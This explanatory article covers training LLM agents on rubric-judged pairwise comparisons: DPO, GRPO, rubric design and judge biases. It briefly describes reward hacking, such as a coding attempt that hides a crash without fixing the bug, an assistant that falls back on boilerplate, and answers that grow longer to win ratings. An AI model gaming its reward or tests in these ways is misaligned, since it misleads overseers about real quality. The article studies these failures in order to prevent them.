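# Training an agent on its own rubric-judged comparisons, and what to do when it stops improving

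## The training loop and its parts

In training on rubric-judged comparisons, a language model attempts a task several times, a judge (usually another language model) uses written criteria (the rubric) to compare the attempts, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the preferred ones more likely. This method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a number for each try (the reward), and shifts towards whatever earned more. Much recent work applies this method to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command.

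### One round with a coding agent

Consider an invented example in which a team wants its agent to get better at fixing bugs. The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The team gives it a code repository and a report that a date parser crashes on 29 February. An *attempt* is the policy's complete output on a task, which is a single answer for a chatbot and the whole sequence of actions and observations for an agent. It is also called a trajectory or rollout. The policy makes four attempts at this bug, which differ because sampling involves chance. Attempt A reproduces the crash, repairs the faulty function, writes a test and runs it. B makes a similar repair but stops without running anything. C repairs the function but breaks another date format. D catches the error and returns an empty value, so the parser no longer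 crashes but still can't handle the date.

To compare the four, the team writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are often weighted. The term "rubric" comes from educational measurement. An attempt either meets or fails each *criterion*, such as "runs the relevant tests after the last edit". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a rubric four properties: its criteria are written in natural language, explicitly organised and independent of one another, and each can be checked separately and reproducibly.

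The *judge* is the language model that applies the rubric and returns a verdict (some papers call it a verifier or grader). Here it receives the bug report, the rubric and two attempts, and returns the better attempt. A *preference pair* is two attempts at the same task with a label saying which is better, so four attempts can form six pairs. A *preference model* is fitted to these pairs to predict which of two attempts will win, usually by giving each a score. Both models rate attempts, but the judge uses written criteria, so changing the rubric can change its verdicts immediately. The preference model is fitted to past verdicts and has to be refitted when the rubric changes, but it can score a single attempt without a new comparison.

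The scores become rewards, and the training algorithm uses them to make the policy more likely to act as in A and less likely to act as in D. The team then samples new attempts from the updated policy and starts over. One pass through attempts, verdicts, preference-model update and policy update is a *round*. The reward that the loop optimises is the *training score*, which many papers call the proxy reward. To check whether the agent got better, the team needs a *reference score*, a measure of quality that the loop never trains on. It can come from people, tests or stronger independent judges. The reference score is better evidence than the training score, but it isn't ground truth, because tests miss bugs and reviewers disagree.

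Further rounds eventually stop helping. *Reward hacking* means raising the training score without the improvement it is meant to measure. For example, attempt D would win this way if the rubric's only criterion were that the crash goes away. A *plateau* is a series of rounds in which the reference score does not rise by more than measurement error. A *saturated criterion*, which nearly every attempt now meets, can cause a plateau. For example, once all four attempts run the tests, the criterion "runs the tests" no longer distinguishes between them.

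Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind for real repositories in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, with some of the parts merged. Their policies were Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Tests sort the attempts at a task into passes and failures, and the current policy, acting as judge, compares pairs of attempts within the same group. For failures, the judge uses a rubric to decide which attempt made more useful progress, including whether it searched the right part of the code, gathered evidence, and failed in a recoverable way. The judge sees a condensed record of each attempt (exact actions, shortened observations, and none of the agent's thinking) and a reference patch, a known fix that the policy never sees when attempting tasks. Each verdict carries a strength from 1 to 3. The loop converts the verdicts into one score per attempt. In the main configuration,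 that score becomes a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15 for failing attempts, on a scale where a pass earns 1, so a failure can never outrank a pass.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the 14-billion-parameter model trained for 400 steps solved 34.7% of tasks, against 32.1% after training on test results alone. The larger model went from 34.4% to 35.5%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.8 points across three evaluation runs, so that gain could be noise. A control experiment is more persuasive evidence that the content of the verdicts contributed to the improvement, because random bonuses in the same range did not reproduce it.

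### From verdicts to an update

The usual way to turn verdicts into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the notation of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the probability that one attempt wins is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing attempts, $r$ is the score that the preference model gives an attempt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the preference model scores the four attempts at 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.6. It then gives A a 73% chance of beating B (a difference of 1.0) and an 89% chance of beating D (2.1). Fitting means choosing scores that make the actual verdicts probable, by minimising $-\log P$ over all pairs.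 If the judge did prefer A to B, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss; had the judge preferred B, it would add 1.31, and the fit would pull the two scores together. Only differences count. Add 10 to all four scores and no probability changes, so a score of 1.5 on one task need not mean what 1.5 means on another. That is why Wu and colleagues rescale their scores within each task.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy on the pairs with no separate preference model. It starts from a common objective: maximise the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the policy. The best policy for that objective has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities:

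$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\Lambda(y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad \Lambda(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces attempt $y$ on task $x$; $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the frozen copy; and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\Lambda(y)$ is the attempt's log-ratio, which is positive if the policy now finds the attempt more probable than the frozen copy does. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the task, so it cancels when one attempt's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

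$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Lambda(y_w) - \Lambda(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. Before the first update the policy equals its frozen copy, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the winner's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the loser's to −3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, and when the two attempts are nearly the same text, the update is close to zero.

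Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works from a number for each attempt instead of a pair. For a group of $G$ attempts at one task, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The four scores above have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.75, so the advantages are about 1.46, 0.13, −0.27 and −1.33. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, which is crude for an agent: a pointless command inside attempt A earns as much credit as the repair itself.

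If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. When rewards come only from tests, this happens whenever all attempts fail or all pass. Wu and colleagues used rubric comparisons to address this problem, so that four failed attempts can still receive different rewards.

### Where the loop came from

This training loop descends directly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the judging. Labellers rank several answers to a prompt, and the ranking is split into pairs. A preference model learns from these pairs, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy using the model's scores as the reward. Early RLHF work already used repeated rounds. Wang and colleagues describe an Anthropic study that retrained both the preference model and the policy roughly every week on fresh human comparisons.

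*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, used a separate language model instead of people to judge which replies were less harmful. The model received a conversation, two replies and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and picked the less harmful reply. The team generated 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and fitted a single preference model to the mixture. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained with human labels for harm. The sixteen principles were a forerunner of the rubric, though each comparison used only one. Reward hacking occurred here too, and with too much training the assistant answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

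That preference model stayed fixed while the policy trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saw this as a bottleneck, since a frozen scorer cannot improve along with the model it scores. They had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write and grade the answers. It wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each out of five, adding points for criteria that ranged from basic relevance to expert quality. The best and worst answers formed a pair for DPO, and the newly trained model graded the next round. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) states the design's assumption that every round improves the model's judging as well as its answers.

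The assumption held modestly over two DPO rounds. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. But the average answer more than doubled in length, and evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher, so part of the increase in win rate may be due to length. The model barely improved at mathematics and logical reasoning. To address this, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

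Researchers began using rubrics as a direct source of reward in 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. A small separate judge, gpt-4o-mini, rated sixteen answers per question against that rubric, and GRPO trained the policy on the ratings, without pairs or a preference model. Compared with a policy trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable, because gpt-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers.

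These systems divide the roles differently:

| System | Judge | Preference model | Policy update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | people | separate | reinforcement learning on its scores |
| Bai and colleagues | separate model for harm, people for helpfulness | separate, fitted to both kinds of label | reinforcement learning on its scores |
| Yuan and colleagues | the policy itself | none | DPO |
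| Gunjal and colleagues | separate model | none | GRPO |
| Wu and colleagues | the policy itself, given a reference patch | none; Bradley-Terry scores fitted afresh for each task | group-relative, on test results plus a bonus |

There are also systems that train the judge itself and let it stand in for the preference model.

### Why people use it, and its weak point

The main advantage of using a model as the judge is that it can assess qualities no program can check, such as whether medical advice is sound or a bug fix is clean. Programs are limited to tasks like checking a sum or running a test suite. A model judge also reduces the need for human labels. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of them, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives the time and resources that human review requires as one reason for using AI feedback instead. Bai and colleagues add that when the objective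 changes, a team can edit the principles and rerun the judge rather than collect new labels.

The weakness of this signal is that it comes from a model, which may share the policy's errors. In the date parser example, the policy might treat every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. Attempt A's repair and the test A wrote would then both contain the mistake. A judge that makes the same mistake would prefer A's repair because it looks careful and well tested. Averaging repeated judgments would not help, because averaging removes random errors and this one is the same every time. A hidden test on the year 1900 would catch it.

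Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse an extreme case in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the policy already gives it, so training reinforces answers that already have high probability. They prove that a single update can fail badly from a poor starting model, and that the starting model's influence then fades exponentially over further rounds. In the single-update theorem, failure means that the model gives its own most probable answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that grows confident in a wrong answer counts as a success. The proofs also cover a simplified reward, not a judge with a rubric, so they don't establish whether the systems in the table succeed or fail.

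The stronger systems all use some information from outside the policy. Wu and colleagues use tests to decide pass or fail, and they show the judge a known fix. In a HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics written with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one. A separate judge may also help, though two models trained on much the same text can easily share the same false beliefs.

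## Writing rubrics and collecting pairwise judgements

Suppose the team with the date parser writes the criterion "fixes the bug and tests it properly". Attempt B fixes the function but never runs anything, so it meets half of the criterion. A strict judge will fail B and a lenient one will pass it, and you can't tell from either verdict which half decided it. The judge also has to decide again for every pair what "properly" means. The invented rubric below replaces this criterion with two separate ones, one on 29 February and one on running the tests.

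| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| The parser returns the correct date for 29 February 2024 | 3 |
| Every date format that parsed before the change still parses | 3 |
| The agent runs the relevant tests after its last edit | 2 |
| The changed code is easy to read | 1 |

Hidden tests can settle the criteria on dates, and a search through the agent's commands can settle whether it ran tests. Readability is a matter of judgement, and most of the difficulties below come from criteria like it.

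### Who writes the rubric

Expert rubrics are expensive. HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten each (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Few teams can pay experts to write that many for every training task, so a language model usually writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues gave their model a reference answer. Without a reference answer, the model has to work out what separates a good attempt from a bad one, and a model that is weak at the task may be weak at this too.

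In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to reason about a pair of answers and pick the better one, then measured their accuracy on four benchmarks of labelled answers, with and without rubrics the models had written themselves. With the rubrics, average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu3-8B-SFT, a model from 2024, but rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the newer Qwen3-8B. Since only the older model got worse, the safer reading is that self-written rubrics change little on average. Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B helped both judges, raising Tulu3-8B-SFT to 70.4% and Qwen3-8B to 78.4%.

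The average change is small, but individual rubrics can have large effects in either direction. In a separate experiment, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics per example and had GPT-5 rate them. On 300 hard pairs, Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a highly rated one and 49.3% with a poorly rated one. A team would probably gain less in practice, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The drop with poorly rated rubrics is a stronger reason for caution, since it left the judge at about chance.

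Their remedy is to train both the rubric writer and the judge. For each labelled pair, they sample 16 rubrics and measure how far each one moves the judge towards or away from the correct label. They then use DPO to train the rubric writer to prefer the most helpful rubric over the most misleading one. The judge learns to classify each rubric as helpful or misleading before using it, and at test time it discards those it classifies as misleading. This brought Qwen3-8B to 78.5%, level with the rubrics from the model four times its size, but Tulu3 reached only 58.3%. The method doesn't need expert-written rubrics, but it still needs about 5,000 labelled pairs to start.

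Model-written rubrics also tend to contain overlapping criteria. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a public dataset in which most rubrics had at least seven criteria, many of them overlapping. This distorts the weights, because testing counts twice if "runs the tests" and "verifies the fix" both appear. When Liu and colleagues deleted a few criteria at random and retrained the judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. They take this as evidence of redundancy, which is plausible, but the judge started at 95.65% on that validation set, and pairs that easy may not need most criteria. In their own procedure, a model quotes evidence from both answers before writing any criteria, and they keep a rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the known preference.

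### Scoring one attempt or comparing two

A *pointwise* judge decides whether one attempt meets each criterion, while a *pairwise* judge decides which of two attempts is better. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for pointwise judging because it records which criteria an attempt failed, which a single pairwise verdict does not. The weighted total can also serve directly as a reward, and comparing two totals still gives a preference. When they checked GPT-4o's pointwise labels by hand on 100 answers, they agreed with 90.9% of the criterion decisions (weighted by importance) and with 96.0% of the 50 preferences derived from the totals. Disagreements clustered in soft criteria such as completeness and clarity. The preference figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because the dataset deliberately included very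 good and very bad answers.

Pointwise judging loses the differences that a yes-or-no answer can't express. If attempts A and B both count as "easy to read", the criterion gives them the same mark even when one is plainly easier. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, built their judge around such differences. It first lists how the two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria for those differences under a general guideline, and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 to +2. Ordinary code outside the judge combines the verdicts:

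$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$, positive if attempt $i$ is better than attempt $j$, and $w_k$ is its weight. On RewardBench v2, a benchmark of labelled answers, this method reached 90.7% accuracy. A pointwise version reached 86.1%, and a version that wrote its criteria from the question alone, before seeing the answers, reached 86.2%. Refining the general guideline against some 2,000 human-labelled pairs mattered about as much, since accuracy was 85.4% with the experts' first draft. A policy trained on the system's rewards averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, against 69.4 with pointwise rewards, though this comparison covers a single policy model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that sees both answers while writing the criteria may already favour one of them and write criteria to suit.

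Pairwise judging helps more with some criteria than others. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. For short fiction, the version trained with pairwise rewards beat the untrained model in 73.9% of comparisons and the version trained with absolute scores in 55.7%. On HealthBench the difference was small, with a gain over the untrained model of 14.6% for pairwise rewards and 13.4% for absolute scores. They attribute this to health criteria such as "lists all side effects" having a definite answer, whereas "has a clear plot structure" is easier to judge by comparison. For the date parser, this suggests using pointwise checks for dates and tests, and a pairwise verdict for readability.

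Pointwise scoring would also save money. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria a judge has to return 364 verdicts per task to compare every pair, but only 104 to score each attempt separately. Jia and colleagues cut the number of pairs by comparing the other attempts only with one chosen at random. Judging still took 45% of each training step's time, with 128 GPUs serving the judge.

### One verdict for the rubric or one per criterion

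A pairwise judge can read the whole rubric and name a winner, or it can name a winner on each criterion. Motwani and colleagues give a mathematical argument for separate verdicts. Let $\Delta_m$ be the true gap between two attempts on criterion $m$, and suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Asked only about that criterion, it prefers the first attempt with probability

$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m)$$

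where $\beta$ now stands for how sharply the judge responds to a gap. If the judge gives one verdict for the whole rubric, the criterion enters with its weight $\alpha_m$, and the weighted gaps on all the other criteria enter as a sum $Z_m$:

$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big)$$

With four equally weighted criteria and $\beta = 1$, an attempt that is better by 2 on testing and equal on everything else wins the separate verdict on testing 88% of the time, but the overall verdict only 62% of the time. If the other attempt is better by 2 on readability, the gaps cancel and each attempt wins the overall verdict half the time, even though they differ clearly on both criteria.

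To measure the loss, the argument uses Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. For a yes-or-no verdict with probability $p$, the information about $\Delta_m$ is $(p')^2 / [p(1-p)]$, where $p'$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with $\Delta_m$. That rate is $\beta\, p(1-p)$ for the separate verdict and $\alpha_m$ times as steep for the overall one, and squaring it gives

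$$I_{\text{hol}} = I_{\text{crit}} \, \alpha_m^2 \, \frac{v_{\text{hol}}}{v_{\text{crit}}}$$

Here $I$ is the information in each kind of verdict, and $v = p(1-p)$. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, $\alpha_m = 1/K$, so $I_{\text{hol}}/I_{\text{crit}}$ is on the order of $1/K^2$. With five criteria, an overall verdict carries about 1/25 as much information about any one criterion as a verdict on that criterion does.

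Motwani and colleagues call this analysis informal, and it needs several assumptions besides equal weights and the Bradley-Terry model. The judge must respond equally sharply to both kinds of question. The gaps on the other criteria must stay fixed, which favours the overall verdict, since in practice nobody knows $Z_m$. Neither comparison can be close to certain, though if both probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the ratio stays within a factor of 2.8 of $1/K^2$. The assumption of equal sharpness looks the weakest, because a judge asked only about readability may still favour the attempt whose repair works. The other criteria would then affect the separate verdict as well.

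If each verdict takes its own call to the judge, the advantage of separate verdicts is a factor of $K$ per call rather than $K^2$, because judging $K$ criteria separately takes $K$ calls. Under the same assumptions, and when the odds are near even, separate verdicts have no advantage for estimating the average gap across the rubric, because $K$ independent overall verdicts are as informative as one verdict on each criterion. Separate verdicts are worth using when the team needs to know which criterion an attempt won on, for instance to change the weights later or to find a criterion that the judge applies badly. None of the ablations in *Rubric Curriculum RL* changes only the choice between separate and overall verdicts, so its experiments don't settle which is better.

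### Position, length and the judge's own style

A judge may prefer whichever attempt comes first, or whichever comes second. The standard test is to judge each pair in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change in the preferred attempt a position flip. The bias varies widely between judges. On SummEval, a dataset of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position on SummEval, by 273 to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A team therefore can't measure the bias once and apply the same correction to other judges or datasets.

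Stronger judges are more consistent, but the training loop gives them similar answers that are hard to compare. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on answers from six different models and on six answers from a single model, which is closer to what a policy in training produces. Inconsistency was about 200% higher on the single-model answers, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep their preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Among the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), only GPT-5.4 had no clear leftover order preference in either test condition.

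The precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times, as Jia and colleagues do. This doubles the number of verdicts. Randomising the order needs only one verdict per pair and balances the bias across the dataset, but each affected pair still carries a wrong or arbitrary label. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also finds that the order of items in the rubric prompt changed the top-ranked answer in 21–38% of cases, even for the judge with the least position bias, and suggests shuffling them.

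Biases toward length and polish are harder to remove, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't affect them. RM-Bench, another benchmark of labelled pairs, roughly measures these biases. The better answer is more polished in its easy pairs and less polished in its hard pairs. Liu and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference model from 2024, fell from 89.0% on the easy pairs to 46.6% on the hard ones, below chance. Their 14-billion-parameter judge with generated rubrics fell only from 90.9% to 83.4%. The two systems differ in more than the rubric, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

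For coding attempts, it is better to require the judge to cite a command or a changed line for each verdict than to apply a flat length penalty, because an agent that reproduces the crash and runs the tests leaves a longer record than one that guesses. The team can then take pairs that the hidden tests score equally and count how often the longer attempt wins. If it wins far more than half the time, the team should review the cited evidence.

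Judges also favour their own output. Pombal and colleagues measured this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by treating each unit test as a criterion. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed code that had failed a test, then divided the rate for the judge's own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts, so its high ratio probably reflects how rarely it passed other models' failures. On HealthBench, where mistakes are more common, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges.

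Self-preference bias was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in pointwise judging. It was also slightly stronger when the judge saw one criterion at a time instead of the whole list, which is a small reason not to ask for a separate verdict on each criterion. In this loop, though, both attempts usually come from the same policy, so the bias matters most when the team compares the policy with another model, or when a policy that judges its own attempts gives them absolute scores. It could also lead the judge to prefer the attempt that is closer to its usual style. Hiding the author's name helps little, and removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Where a program can check the criterion, the team should use the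 program.

### Verdicts that form a cycle

Sometimes a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this because it gives each attempt one score, and scores cannot form a cycle. Fitted to a perfect cycle, it assigns all three attempts the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Their win rates are also equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

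*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier work found cycles to be common, and worse for weaker judges. The rate depends a lot on the method. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o had an intransitivity rate of 2% on one dataset when it answered on a five-point scale and the researchers averaged over its probabilities for each answer. Asking the judge to reason first made its pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more cyclic, so a low cycle rate doesn't prove that a judge is good. Likewise, Feng and colleagues found that self-written rubrics reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16.1%, while Kawabata and Sugawara found that they barely improved accuracy.

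Some cycles arise even when every ranking is correct. Suppose the judge ranks the attempts A, B, C on the repair, B, C, A on testing and C, A, B on readability. If the attempt that wins more criteria wins the pair, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such cycles to be widespread when it combined accuracy and efficiency measures of real models by majority. The combining rule causes these cycles. Adding up weighted scores for each attempt cannot produce a cycle, and in this example it would give a three-way tie if the criteria had equal weights and the gaps between adjacent scores were all equal.

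It helps to judge every pair on a small sample of tasks and count the cycles before choosing a scheme that uses fewer comparisons. Rewording the prompt may not help much; *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt with six templates did not. Comparing every attempt with a single anchor keeps cycles out of the data, but it also hides the judge's inconsistency, because the judge never sees the pairs that would reveal it.

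### Ties and preference strength

Here is an invented verdict on attempts A and B under the rubric from the start of the section. It uses Jia and colleagues' scale, with positive numbers favouring A, and applies their rule about contradictions to each criterion separately.

| Criterion | Weight | A shown first | B shown first | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct date for 29 February | 3 | 0 | 0 | tie |
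| Old formats still parse | 3 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Runs tests after last edit | 2 | +2 | +2 | A, strongly |
| Easy to read | 1 | −1 | +1 | depends on order |

As evidence, the judge cites A's test command and the end of B's record, where B edits the function and stops. The weighted score is $(2 \times 2)/9 = 0.44$, a mild preference for A. With the original compound criterion, at a weight of 5, the score would have been 1.11 if the judge failed B for not testing and 0 if it considered only the repair.

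The dates score zero because both repairs return the correct date, so the attempts are tied. Readability scores zero because the judge chose whichever attempt came second, so that zero reflects the judge's position preference. Many systems treat these cases alike. Pombal and colleagues, for example, record a tie whenever the two orders give different winners, though they count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. A real tie can enter the Bradley-Terry fit as half a win for each attempt, which pulls their scores together. A contradiction from a judge with a strong position preference is better left out, because the preference may have hidden a real difference.

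Two judges may use the same preference scale differently, and a "+2" from either is not a measured quantity. Motwani and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the share of other attempts that an attempt beats. That share doesn't change if the judge stretches its scale, but it also doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. An alternative is to average the scores of the possible verdicts, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If it puts 40% on "A slightly better" (+1), 35% on "equal" (0) and 25% on "B much better" (−2), the most likely verdict favours A, but the average is $0.40 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 2 = -0.10$, slightly in favour of B. A pair with a score that close to zero is best treated as a tie or judged again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the same judge reversed its verdict across repeated runs most often on nearly tied pairs.

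Whatever rule it picks, the team should store the verdict on each criterion in each order, along with the cited evidence. The team can then change the weights or the treatment of ties without collecting the judgements again.

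## Updating the preference model

The team uses its stored verdicts to update the model that will score the next attempts. The oldest design uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a network to the compared pairs, and the network outputs one number per attempt. Newer designs train the judge itself, either on pairs with a known winner or on the judge's own pooled verdicts.

### One Bradley-Terry update

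Suppose the preference model scores attempt A at 0.4 and attempt B at 0.0 (the numbers are invented). It therefore gives B a $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.40$ chance of winning. The judge then prefers B. Taking one step to reduce $-\log P$ moves the two scores by the same amount in opposite directions:

$$r_B \leftarrow r_B + \eta(1-p), \qquad r_A \leftarrow r_A - \eta(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model had given the actual winner and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.5$ the step is $0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.30$, so A falls to 0.10 and B rises to 0.30. The model now gives B a 55% chance of winning, and the loss on this pair drops from 0.91 to 0.60.

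The factor $1-p$ makes the step larger when the model gave the judge's verdict a low probability. If the judge had preferred A, as the model predicted, the step would have been only 0.20. If the model had given A a probability of 95% and the judge chose B, the step would have been 0.475, close to the maximum of 0.5. Large steps are useful when the model is wrong, but wrong labels on easy pairs also produce them, so a few such labels can make the model much worse.

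Repeating the update on a single verdict pushes the scores apart without limit, because the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. Conflicting verdicts stop this. If the judge compares A and B ten times and picks B seven times, the best fit gives B a 70% chance of being picked, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85.

In practice the model doesn't store a separate score for each attempt, unless the team fits scores afresh within each task, as Wu and colleagues do. A network with weights $\phi$ computes every score, and the update changes those weights:

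$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta(1-p)\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_B) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_A)\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\phi$ stands for the direction in weight space that raises a score fastest. The update strengthens whatever features B has and A lacks. If B is both shorter and cleaner than A, this pair can't show which difference mattered, and the network may learn to reward short attempts on every other task. Shared weights let the preference model score attempts that nobody has compared, but its mistakes affect those scores too.

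### A judge that writes criteria before its verdict

A single score also gives no reason why B won. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, replace the scoring network with two language models, a rubric writer and a judge. The writer sees only the task. The judge sees the task, the rubric and both answers, comments on each criterion and names a winner. Both start from Qwen3-8B and first imitate synthetic examples of rubrics and judgements. The system, Rubric-ARM, then trains them in alternation on pairs with a known preference:

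1. Freeze the writer, have it write one rubric for each pair, and store the rubrics.
2. Train the judge with GRPO. A judgement earns 1 if it names the known winner, plus a bonus for covering every criterion and ending in a clear decision.
3. Freeze the updated judge and train the writer with GRPO. The judge applies each sampled rubric once, and the rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the known winner.
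4. Repeat with a new share of the data.

A rubric is good if it leads the current judge to the right answer, so no one has to label rubrics as good or bad.

If both models changed at once, a rubric that earned 1 at one step could earn 0 at the next because the judge had changed in between. Xu and colleagues also argue that the writer's training signal is noisier than the judge's. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge picks the known winner when using rubric $r$. Let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients of the log-probability of the judge's output and of the rubric, and let $g$ be the estimated gradient that an update follows. Then

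$$\text{Var}(g_{\text{judge}} \mid r) = p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

$$\text{Var}(g_{\text{writer}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_r \rVert^2\big] + \text{Var}\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The variance in the judge's update comes only from chance in its own verdicts. The variance in the rubric writer's update has a second term, because different rubrics earn different average rewards and move the update in different directions.

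An invented example shows how large that term can be. The writer picks one of two rubrics with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the choice, so $u_r$ is +0.5 for one rubric and −0.5 for the other. The judge is right 90% of the time with one and 50% with the other. The true gradient is 0.1 in favour of the better rubric. The variance of a single-sample estimate is 0.165, of which 0.0425 comes from chance in whether the judge is right and 0.1225 from the difference between rubrics. The standard deviation is therefore 0.41, about four times the gradient, so it makes sense to give the writer a judge that has already stabilised.

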